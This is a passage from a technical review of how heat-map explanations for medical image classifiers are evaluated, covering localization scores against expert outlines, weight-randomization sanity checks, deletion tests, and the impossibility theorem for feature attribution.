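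Many overlays show only values above a cut-off, which researchers also need to convert a map into a box or an outline. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. The choice of cut-off can greatly change the apparent size of a finding. If a round hot spot's values fall off from the centre in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a cut-off at 15% of the maximum draws a patch 7.8 cm across, compared with 4.7 cm at 50% and 2.7 cm at 80%. The largest patch would cover much of the lower lung and suggest extensive pneumonia, while the smallest could look like a single mass, although the classifier, the image and the attribution method are the same.

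## How well heat maps locate disease

Researchers test localization by comparing a heat map's hot area with experts' outlines of the abnormality. An ordinary classifier is trained without such outlines, so any success its heat map has at locating disease is a by-product of learning to predict the labels.

### Scoring a map against an outline

The hit rate, which researchers often call the pointing game, depends only on the hottest point of each map, regardless of the size or shape of the rest of the hot area.

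The other common score, intersection over union (IoU), takes the whole hot area into account. Someone first has to cut the map at a threshold so that the hot patch has an edge. Then

IoU = (area inside both the patch and the outline) / (area inside at least one of them)

A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. Suppose a patient has a square lesion measuring 3 cm by 3 cm, and the hottest point of each map is at the centre of its patch:

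| Hot patch | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Hottest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 cm, centred on the lesion | 9 cm² | 64 cm² | 0.14 | Hit |
| 3 × 3 cm, 1 cm to the side | 6 cm² | 12 cm² | 0.50 | Hit |
| 3 × 3 cm, 2 cm to the side | 3 cm² | 15 cm² | 0.20 | Miss |

The large patch covers the entire lesion and counts as a hit, but it has a lower IoU than the small patch, which counts as a miss. The large patch might be enough for a radiologist who only wants to know where to look again, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to measure the lesion.

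The IoU depends heavily on the threshold. The round hot spot in the previous section was 7.8 cm, 4.7 cm or 2.7 cm across, depending on whether the software cut it at 15%, 50% or 80% of its maximum. For a round lesion 3 cm wide with the same centre, the IoU would be 0.15, 0.41 or 0.81. Many studies use Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the map's values into a high group and a low group. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), which maps brain tumours on MRI, instead picks the threshold for each image that best matches the true outline. Even so, the average IoU was 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.259 for Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location separately. A hospital would not have the true outline, so its results would probably be worse.

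Hit rates also depend on how hits are counted, so two equal rates may reflect different performance. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for hottest. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), a widely used software package counts a hit if any of the tied pixels falls inside the outline. On ordinary photographs, checking one randomly chosen tied pixel instead removed most of LIME's advantage. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests how well language models that accept images locate findings on chest radiographs. The model names one cell of a grid, and the answer usually counts as a hit only if at least half of that cell lies inside the outline.

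The meaning of an overlap score also depends on what the experts outlined. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures how much the heat maps overlap with the whole lung fields. This checks whether the heat stays within the lungs, so a map centred on healthy lung could score well without marking the pneumonia.

An IoU of 1 is not a realistic target, because even experts don't draw identical boundaries. When radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs for *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, pairs of boxes had an average IoU of about 0.92, even though these structures are large and have fairly clear borders. Experts agree less about the edge of a hazy opacity. A heat map's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a second expert would have scored on the same images.

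### Seven methods and a radiologist benchmark

Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps with radiologists at locating findings on chest radiographs in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten findings on the 668 radiographs of the CheXpert test set. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Saporta and colleagues scored both the heat maps and the second group against the first group's outlines. The second group knew which findings were present, so the benchmark measures only how well they could locate them.

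Saporta and colleagues left pneumonia out of the ten findings because they regard it as a clinical diagnosis, not a radiological one. For the patient with the cough, the closest findings would be consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air) and the broader category of airspace opacity.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods. Four of them, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, were introduced above. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the network's late feature maps, regardless of the finding. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal responses to the image with its responses to a reference image. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three convolutional networks, and the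 other four methods on DenseNet-121 only. To make the results more stable, they averaged the predictions and the maps over many trained copies of each network.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally performed best, so that combination was compared with the radiologists. The radiologists' hit rate averaged 0.814, and Grad-CAM's was 29.4% lower on average, or roughly 0.57. Grad-CAM did significantly worse on seven of the ten findings, and the difference was not significant on the other three.

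The average gap in overlap was smaller, at 24.0%. Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists on five findings and a significantly higher one on two, atelectasis and consolidation. Its IoU for consolidation was more than double theirs, but the radiologists' own points fell inside the reference outlines for that finding only 51% of the time. When experts disagree this much about where a finding is, a higher IoU than one group of them doesn't show that the map has located it. The radiologists' highest average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

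A classifier can evidently detect a finding accurately even when its heat map locates it poorly. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, one of its best. But Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.163, and its hottest point fell on a device 35.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for lung lesions, a category that includes nodules and masses. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 65.9% lower. The 95% interval for the hit-rate gap is wide, from 35.3% to 91.7%, because the test set contains few lesions. Lung lesions may still be where a radiologist would most want help, since a small nodule is much easier to miss than an enlarged heart.

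Saporta and colleagues then tested which features of an abnormality were associated with poor localization, scaling each feature from 0 to 1 for each finding. Going from the smallest abnormality to the largest was associated with a 0.566 increase in Grad-CAM's IoU. Going from the most compact to the most elongated was associated with a 0.425 decrease, and going from the smoothest outline to the most irregular with a 0.256 decrease. The number of separate abnormalities had no clear effect on either score, although their visual inspection had suggested that the maps tended to merge several abnormalities into one large patch.

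Some of the size effect is arithmetic, because a patch that cannot shrink below a few centimetres will overlap poorly with anything much smaller, as in the first row of the table above. But the effect also held for hits, and the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists widened for small or elongated abnormalities. Grad-CAM builds its map on a coarse grid, so it cannot outline a small nodule as tightly as a radiologist can. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the grid is part of the cause.

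They also found better overlap when the network was more confident, and suggested that heat maps might be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. The evidence for a link with confidence is weaker than for a link with size. Across all findings, the rank correlation between probability and IoU was 0.285. Some of that correlation is built in, because they first blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a chosen level, which automatically gave an IoU of 0 to any disease the network missed. Hits, which they analysed only on radiographs where the finding was present, became more common as confidence rose for just four of the ten findings.

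### A newer network on the same radiographs

These results are for networks and methods from 2022 or earlier. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) used the same outlines to test two newer designs. The first is EfficientNetV2-S, an ordinary convolutional network, with Grad-CAM applied afterwards. The second cuts the radiograph into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately with the same type of network, and averages the class scores. Its heat map shows the patch scores, so it needs no attribution method. Shifting the image several times and averaging the maps makes the heat map smoother.

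Splitting the radiograph barely reduced accuracy. Over the ten findings, the patch network had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the ordinary network. The table gives the hit rates, including those of Saporta and colleagues' radiologists for comparison. For the last column, Wienholt and colleagues multiplied the patch scores by the network's probability for the whole image.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Patch scores | Patch scores × probability |
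|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.493 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.389 | 0.490 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.464 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.648 |
| Widened heart and vessel shadow | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.320 | 0.419 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.281 |
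| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 | 0.466 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 | 0.498 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.409 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.471 |

The plain patch scores have the best mean of the three kinds of map, but they beat Grad-CAM on only four findings. Three of those are small or thin: lesions, devices and the rim of air in a pneumothorax. This fits Saporta and colleagues' findings on size and shape, and suggests that keeping local evidence separate helps most where Grad-CAM is weakest. The pneumothorax figures are uncertain because there were very few cases. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.5 for Grad-CAM and from 0.5 to 1 for the patch scores.

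The ranking of methods also depends on which images are included. On radiographs where the network correctly called a finding present, Grad-CAM++ had the highest average IoU, 0.238, compared with 0.164 for the plain patch scores. When Wienholt and colleagues added false alarms and missed findings, for which the IoU is 0, the plain patch scores did better than Grad-CAM++, and every average fell below 0.07. They consider the wider measure more clinically relevant because users see false alarms too. That is reasonable, but it combines location errors with classification errors, so the average over correctly detected findings is the better measure of location alone.

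A newer classifier doesn't necessarily produce better heat maps. Grad-CAM's mean was 0.376, well below the roughly 0.57 it reached with the older DenseNet-121. The higher figure comes from Saporta and colleagues, who chose their best combination of method and classifier and averaged the maps of many trained copies. They found that averaging gave a higher hit rate than a single copy for six of the ten findings. This may explain some, but not necessarily all, of the difference.

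### Eyes, bones and three-dimensional scans

Results on chest radiographs don't fully carry over to other images. In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps with experts' markings for two eye diseases. One group of networks was used to detect diabetic retinopathy, which damages the vessels of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Experts had marked tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding, and fatty or cottony deposits on 81 photographs. The other group was used to detect active neovascular macular degeneration, in which fluid collects in or under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. An ophthalmologist had marked the fluid on 71 scans.

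The quality of the maps depended significantly on both the network and the attribution method. Guided backpropagation did consistently well for both diseases, and Ayhan and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for retinal images. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the same method produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". But many signs of diabetic retinopathy are small spots that stand out from their surroundings, so a method that brings out fine detail has a good chance of marking them whether or not it responds much to the diagnosis. The lesions also suit a pixel-level method because they are so small. In a photograph 512 pixels wide, the last layer of one of Ayhan and colleagues' networks has cells 32 pixels across, which is far too coarse to locate a bulge of a few pixels.

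The results for bones are less encouraging. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) covers radiographs of the arm, from the shoulder to the fingers, taken from MURA, a public Stanford collection. Three musculoskeletal radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities on the test images as a reference for localization. Localization was only one of the four criteria behind the title's conclusion, so that conclusion is not solely about whether the maps found the abnormalities.

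Other work on bones has no expert outlines to check the heat maps against. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* turns Grad-CAM maps into boxes, but cautions that these do not establish accurate localization without such a check. The same caution applies when a paper prints a few well-placed maps as examples.

A heat map of a three-dimensional scan can also highlight the wrong slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Of these maps, 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core. Attention maps from a vision transformer did better, but the two models also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how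 much of the improvement came from using attention.

Nguyen and colleagues' survey cites a study with a similar result for pneumothorax. Attention-based maps from vision transformers reproduced the abnormal region better than Grad-CAM did, and physicians rated them more highly. The survey gives no figures for the size of the improvement. A network trained to detect only pneumothorax is also a favourable case for attention, because a simple attention map is the same for every finding, which doesn't matter when there is only one.

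### Evidence outside the outline

All of these scores can penalize a heat map when a good classifier correctly uses parts of the image outside the experts' outline. Radiologists decide whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so the edges of the chest matter as much as the heart. When part of a lung collapses, it can pull the diaphragm upwards. A heat map that marked the raised diaphragm would show a legitimate sign of the disease but still count as a miss if the experts had outlined only the collapsed lung.

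Enlarged hearts may well account for some of the gap in the table above. Wienholt and colleagues point out that people outline the whole heart or point to its middle, whereas heat maps typically mark only the edges the model uses. A map can therefore overlap poorly with the outline even when the model is measuring the right thing. Saporta and colleagues mention a related difficulty with pneumothorax, where the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall is itself evidence.

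This objection doesn't account for every low score. It is hard to think of a good reason why the hottest point of a "support devices" map would miss every device on the image, as it did about two times in three, or why a lung nodule would be best recognised from somewhere else. Even if the model had a sound reason for using another part of the image, the map wouldn't help a radiologist find the nodule. When the map is used to judge the model, however, a miss could mean several things.

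Saporta and colleagues give three possible explanations for a low localization score. The model may rely on the wrong part of the image and the attribution method may show this correctly, the model may be sound and the method wrong, or both may be at fault. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and they conclude that heat maps shouldn't be used to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image. A fourth possibility is that the model uses legitimate evidence outside the outlined area, in which case neither the model nor the method is at fault.

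High scores are also hard to interpret. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a fracture classifier that relies entirely on a letter in the corner of the radiograph, because every fractured bone in its training data came with an "R" and every healthy one with an "L". A faithful map would highlight the letter instead of the fracture, so it would never score a hit. A method that coloured bones at random would get a higher hit rate because it would sometimes mark a fracture. A fixed map could also score well on chest radiographs. The heart is in nearly the same place in every patient, so a map that always marked the middle of the heart would locate most enlarged hearts. Comparing a method with this fixed map would show how much the method adds for the individual patient.

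Some papers treat the hit rate as a test of the explanation. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), on skin lesions, wrongly describes it as objective evidence of faithfulness. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* has a better argument. Its Grad-CAM and occlusion maps highlight the same anatomical regions, and occlusion tests whether hiding a region changes the output. This agreement is some evidence that the regions matter to the model. It doesn't confirm, as the paper claims it does, that the model learned genuine signs of fracture, because a plaster cast or a metal plate would lie in the same place.

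Ayhan and colleagues used the experts' outlines more directly. They treated the outlines as heat maps, altered the image accordingly, and checked how the network's output changed. If hiding the outlined lesions barely changes the output, the network must be able to reach its answer from something else, even if its heat map matches the outlines well.

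## How closely heat maps follow the model

Researchers test whether a heat map is faithful by altering the network's weights or the patient's image and checking whether the map and the output change together. They can also apply a second attribution method to the same prediction and compare the two maps.

### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a developer replaces the weights with random numbers, the network still returns a probability for a radiograph, but the probability is meaningless. An attribution method will draw a heat map for this network too. If this map looks much like the one from the trained network, the original map wasn't showing anything the network had learned.

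Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They scrambled the model's weights one block at a time, starting with the layers nearest the class score and working back to the image. After each step they recomputed the map and measured how similar it was to the original. For Inception v3, a convolutional network for ordinary photographs, this took 17 steps.

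Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the model's learned weights were removed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, didn't change even when none remained. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, didn't change either. Ayhan and colleagues recommend guided backpropagation as a starting point for retinal images, which suggests that a map can agree well with experts' markings even if it depends little on what the model learned in training.

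The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the map shows the sign of each value or only its size. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomized, but the signs of the values changed almost at once. When the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were random. The maps stayed similar for much longer when the signs were ignored, so a viewer who sees only the size of each value would miss most of the change. Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradients by the change in each pixel's brightness, so the structure of the photograph appears in the map whatever the gradients are.

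Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that involves no classifier. They attribute the resemblance to the convolutional design. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter positions around it are active. The pattern of activity, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. They only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. If it does, a map of a chest radiograph could show the ribs and the border of the heart before the network had learned anything about disease.

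For the other test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. On pictures of handwritten digits, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a properly trained network, but the guided backpropagation map still gave positive values to most of the digit. The paper argues that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it can't have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

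These tests are easy to pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that coloured the radiograph at random, using the network's weights to start its random number generator, would pass.

A failure can also be interpreted in more than one way. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the images and the task. In a photograph with one object in the middle, a trained and an untrained network could both produce maps of that object, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images containing several objects and trained networks on a task in which only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because it marked the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

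Developers can also design a method to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes a map for every class and removes pixels that score higher for another class. In an example image of a bird, much of the outline then disappears when the network's weights are random, whereas ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation keeps it. Passing the checks this way does not show that the trained network's maps are more faithful.

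### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues combined weight randomization with three other criteria in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). The figures here come from their 2020 preprint, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 radiographs from a pneumothorax dataset with outlines of the trapped air, and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset with bounding boxes. The test sets held 246 and 601 positive cases, respectively. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 on each dataset, and the classifiers were fairly good, with AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.936.

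Six of the eight attribution methods appeared earlier: gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The other two were XRAI, which divides the image into regions and adds them to the map in order of attribution, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients.

They measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve. At any cut-off for what counts as highlighted, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the experts' outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area combines the results from all cut-offs, and a perfect score is 1. Their low baseline was a single map used for every patient, the average of all outlines in the training and validation images. Their high baseline came from networks trained directly on outlines or boxes.

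For pneumothorax, the fixed map scored 0.142, compared with 0.224 for XRAI, 0.024 for the worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) and 0.404 for the network trained on outlines. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465, XRAI 0.519 and the network trained on boxes 0.596. XRAI was the only one of the eight methods that beat the fixed map on either dataset, so the other seven located pneumonia in individual patients no better than a map of where it usually appears. On the pneumonia images, the two smoothed methods located disease better with a randomized network than with the trained one.

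The weight test compared heat maps using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. A method passed if its maps from the trained and the fully scrambled network were less similar than maps of two randomly chosen radiographs.

Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two separately trained copies of Inception v3, and reproducibility is the similarity between maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. Both had a low bar of 0.5. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the similarity after scrambling and the threshold it had to fall below.

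| Method | Beats the fixed map | Weight test, pneumothorax | Weight test, pneumonia | Repeatability above 0.5 | Reproducibility above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | No | Fail (0.250; 0.239) | Pass (0.173; 0.200) | No | No |
| SmoothGrad | No | Fail (0.565; 0.314) | Pass (0.253; 0.315) | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Fail (0.306; 0.239) | Fail (0.230; 0.212) | No | No |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No | Fail (0.567; 0.501) | Pass (0.324; 0.600) | No | No |
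| Grad-CAM | No | Pass (0.430; 0.435) | Pass (0.369; 0.542) | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | Yes | Fail (0.814; 0.631) | Fail (0.723; 0.646) | Yes | Pneumonia only |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Pass (0.355; 0.359) | Pass (0.234; 0.299) | Pneumonia only | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Pass (0.409; 0.627) | Pass (0.494; 0.564) | Yes | Pneumonia only |

Every method failed at least one criterion, which is the result people usually cite, but some of the individual results were narrow passes or failures. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while gradients failed by 0.011. The standard deviations were between 0.046 and 0.106, so these results are close to ties.

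The thresholds also differ between methods. Scrambling changed the gradient maps more than the Grad-CAM maps, with similarity falling to 0.250 for gradients and 0.430 for Grad-CAM, yet gradients failed and Grad-CAM passed. Gradient maps are speckled, so two patients' maps have little in common to begin with, and similarity has to fall further to get below the threshold.

Guided backpropagation's result conflicts less with the earlier finding on photographs than it appears to. The method technically passed, but Arun and colleagues report that its maps stayed above the threshold until they had scrambled the last block, by which point the network retained nothing it had learned.

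XRAI did best on localization and repeatability but failed the weight test on both datasets. It forms its regions from the appearance of the radiograph, so the same radiograph would give similar regions with any classifier, which could explain both results.

Repeatability is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence, and faithful maps of them should then differ, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Low repeatability still matters in a hospital, because if a manufacturer retrained its product, the map for the patient with the cough could look quite different even though the probability stayed near 0.82. SmoothGrad's repeatability score on pneumothorax was only 0.176, compared with 0.976 for two copies of the network trained on outlines.

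"Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging" recommends detection or segmentation networks for locating disease. That is sensible, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what an existing classifier relies on.

Grad-CAM has done better on the weight test in later work on medical images. Chapagai and colleagues found that its maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals once the final layer was randomized, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

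*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) adds a control that uses no classifier. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from the surrounding tissue. If the heat map and this simple filter both do worse in dense breasts than in other breasts, the lesions may just be harder to see. A larger gap for the heat map would need another explanation, such as the classifier or the attribution method. The audit also repeats the comparison with randomized networks to test whether the gap depends on learned weights.

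### Removing the hottest pixels

The weight test shows only that a map depends on the network. Deletion tests are meant to check whether the map marks the pixels the output depends on. The tester ranks the pixels of a radiograph from hottest to coldest, removes the hottest few per cent, usually by painting them one fixed colour, and runs the classifier again. The tester repeats this until no pixels are left, then plots the predicted probability against the share of the image removed. If the map is faithful, the curve should drop early and the area under it should be small.

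Suppose a tester uses one heat map to remove a quarter of the pixels at a time, and the model's probability for the patient falls from 0.82 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.22. With a second map, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.75, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, and the area is 0.52. The first map scores better because its area is smaller.

An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a large area under the curve is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising both measures. The two can favour different maps, because deletion tests whether a map finds the pixels the classifier needs, while insertion tests whether it finds pixels that are enough by themselves. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on photographs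 of diseased leaves, considers insertion more informative for its images, where one leaf fills most of the picture.

Like occlusion maps, both tests are flawed because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The probability of pneumonia may fall because the removed pixels showed the disease, or because the network reacts to black patches in a lung. Using another colour doesn't solve the problem, since black resembles air and white resembles dense tissue, so either could look like evidence of some disease.

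The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Following a Grad-CAM map removes one smooth patch, while following a gradient map removes thousands of scattered dots. If the probability falls faster for the dots, the gradient map gets the better score, even though the network may only be reacting to the speckled texture. If the removed patch has the outline of the lesion, the hole still shows the lesion's size and position.

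*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes how Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from the images and trained a new network on what was left, so that the gaps were no longer unfamiliar. Several attribution methods then did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels. However, the new network can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. If it stays accurate, the remaining pixels contain enough information for a diagnosis, but the original network may still have depended on the removed ones.

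A newer procedure, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original network and replaces removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, so the altered image looks more natural. The mammography audit uses it to remove between 1% and 20% of the breast, once starting with the hottest pixels and once with the coldest. The result is the drop in the classifier's score when the hottest pixels are removed minus the drop when the coldest are removed. It is above 0 for a faithful map and 0 for an uninformative one. Both removals damage the image by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels some of the effect of the damage, but it may not cancel all of it because the hottest and coldest pixels can form different shapes.

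The audit also includes a test that needs no heat map. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, records how far the score drops, and subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue, so a heat map that misses the lesion has left out something important. Without a positive result, a map that highlights other areas might be right.

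With vision transformers, a tester can remove some patches more cleanly by blocking attention to them instead of painting over them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends this for transformers and notes that it is not yet common in medical imaging.

### Small changes that separate the map from the output

Researchers can also alter a radiograph so slightly that the change is hard to see, then compare the effects on the map and the probability. If the probability changes, a faithful map should usually change too. If neither the image nor the probability changes noticeably, most users would expect the map to stay the same.

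Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested seven methods in this way on 191,229 chest radiographs from CheXpert and 7,022 brain MRI images. They calculated the correlation between changes in the map and changes in the prediction. On the chest radiographs, the best scores were 0.25 for sensitivity (the map changes when the prediction changes) and 0.12 for robustness (the map stays stable when the prediction does). They also lowered the AUROC of a commercial vendor's prototype by 8.6% without affecting the heat maps. Two radiologists, shown 270 pairs of radiographs, identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

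These alterations show that the map or the prediction can change without the other, but not how often this happens with the ordinary noise of an X-ray machine. The failure of sensitivity is more worrying if heat maps are used as warnings, because a classifier could start making errors while its maps look the same as before, and the clinician would have no reason from the maps to doubt it.

Low robustness is harder to interpret, because a map can jump even when the method works exactly as designed. Take a class score that depends on the brightness *x* of one pixel:

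s = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The second term adds a tiny ripple to a straight line. At x = 0 the gradient is 11. At x = 0.00314 it is −9, although the score has changed by only about 0.003. Gradient maps at these two points would show strong evidence for the finding and then strong evidence against it. Both maps would be correct, since each gives the true slope at its own point, but maps this unstable are of no use to a clinician looking at one radiograph. Smilkov and colleagues found similar swings in real networks when they added invisible noise to photographs.

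### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Hospitals usually see one heat map per finding, made with a method chosen by the software's developer, and another method might have produced a different map. Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the same predictions and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Their score is the share of the map's total value inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so an even map scores 1.

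For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.657 to 0.792 between their scores across the hospitals. LIME agreed poorly with both (0.063 to 0.454). For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.508 to 0.615), while Grad-CAM correlated with them at only 0.079 to 0.222. A developer who finds that two methods agree on one network therefore can't assume that they will agree on another.

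Two maps can also agree quite easily on this measure. One could have its hot spot in the left lung and the other in the right, and both would get the same score. The figures therefore probably understate how often radiologists using different methods would look in different places.

Such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of the methods is wrong, but the developer can't use the prediction to decide which map to show. If they choose the one that looks most like what a radiologist would draw, they are selecting for plausibility, and the clinician won't see the maps they rejected.

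Agreement between heat-map methods is also limited evidence that the maps follow the model. Methods that multiply by the image can all show the same ribs, and two methods that use the same late feature maps have the same coarse grid.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about a model. A better dataset or finer grid would not remove this limit. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if that feature's function were the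 whole model.

The problem already appears with one feature. Let *x* be the density of an area at the base of the lung, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as the patient's value. With only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution:

attribution = f(1) − f(0)

Integrated Gradients gets there by adding up the slope along the whole path from 0 to 1, and the slopes of a function over a path always add up to its total change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the general version, in which the fundamental theorem of calculus makes Integrated Gradients exactly complete. Here are three possible class scores:

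| Class score | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Value at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.77 |

All three functions give the area the same shade of red. If the area became slightly denser, the first function's score would rise, the second's would barely change and the third's would fall. The third function rises above 1 before the patient's value and is already falling at that point, but the attribution records only the difference between the function's start and end values. A clinician who took the red patch to mean that slightly denser lung would make pneumonia more likely could be right, wrong or somewhere in between, depending on the function.

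Two models can also respond identically to small changes in a patient's input and still receive different attributions. Suppose the score behaves like x² near the patient's value but bends at lower values, so that it reaches 0.9 at the baseline instead of 0. The attribution drops from 1 to 0.1, although the model's behaviour near the patient's value is unchanged. Bending the function elsewhere could produce any attribution for the same local behaviour, so the size of the attribution carries no information about that behaviour.

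To make this precise, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a test. The user sees the attribution and has to decide whether a statement about the model is true, such as "the score rises if this feature increases a little". Sensitivity is how reliably the user's rule accepts the statement when it is true, and specificity is how reliably it rejects the statement when it is false, in each case for the model on which the rule does worst. For any rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

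sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A user who ignored the map and said "yes" at random 80% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2, which also add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the statement concerns the model's behaviour near the patient's value and the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. The range of possible models must also include functions that bend freely between the neighbourhood and the baseline, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Linearity extends the one-feature argument to images, because a flexible network can be a sum of one-pixel functions, each with its own bend.

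The result wouldn't hold if the model were a plain weighted sum, since the slope would be the same everywhere and the attribution would reveal its direction. In a network with class activation maps, the last step, from the feature maps to the score, is such a sum. The steps from the pixels to the feature maps aren't, so this exception doesn't show that the map is accurate about the pixels. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which are not complete in the required sense, but other tests are still needed to show whether they are faithful.

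The theorem describes the worst case. Any rule for reading the map will fail on some network, but a rule might work on the networks people train on radiographs, so this has to be tested by experiment. In Bilodeau and colleagues' own experiments with image classifiers, the results were still close to random guessing.

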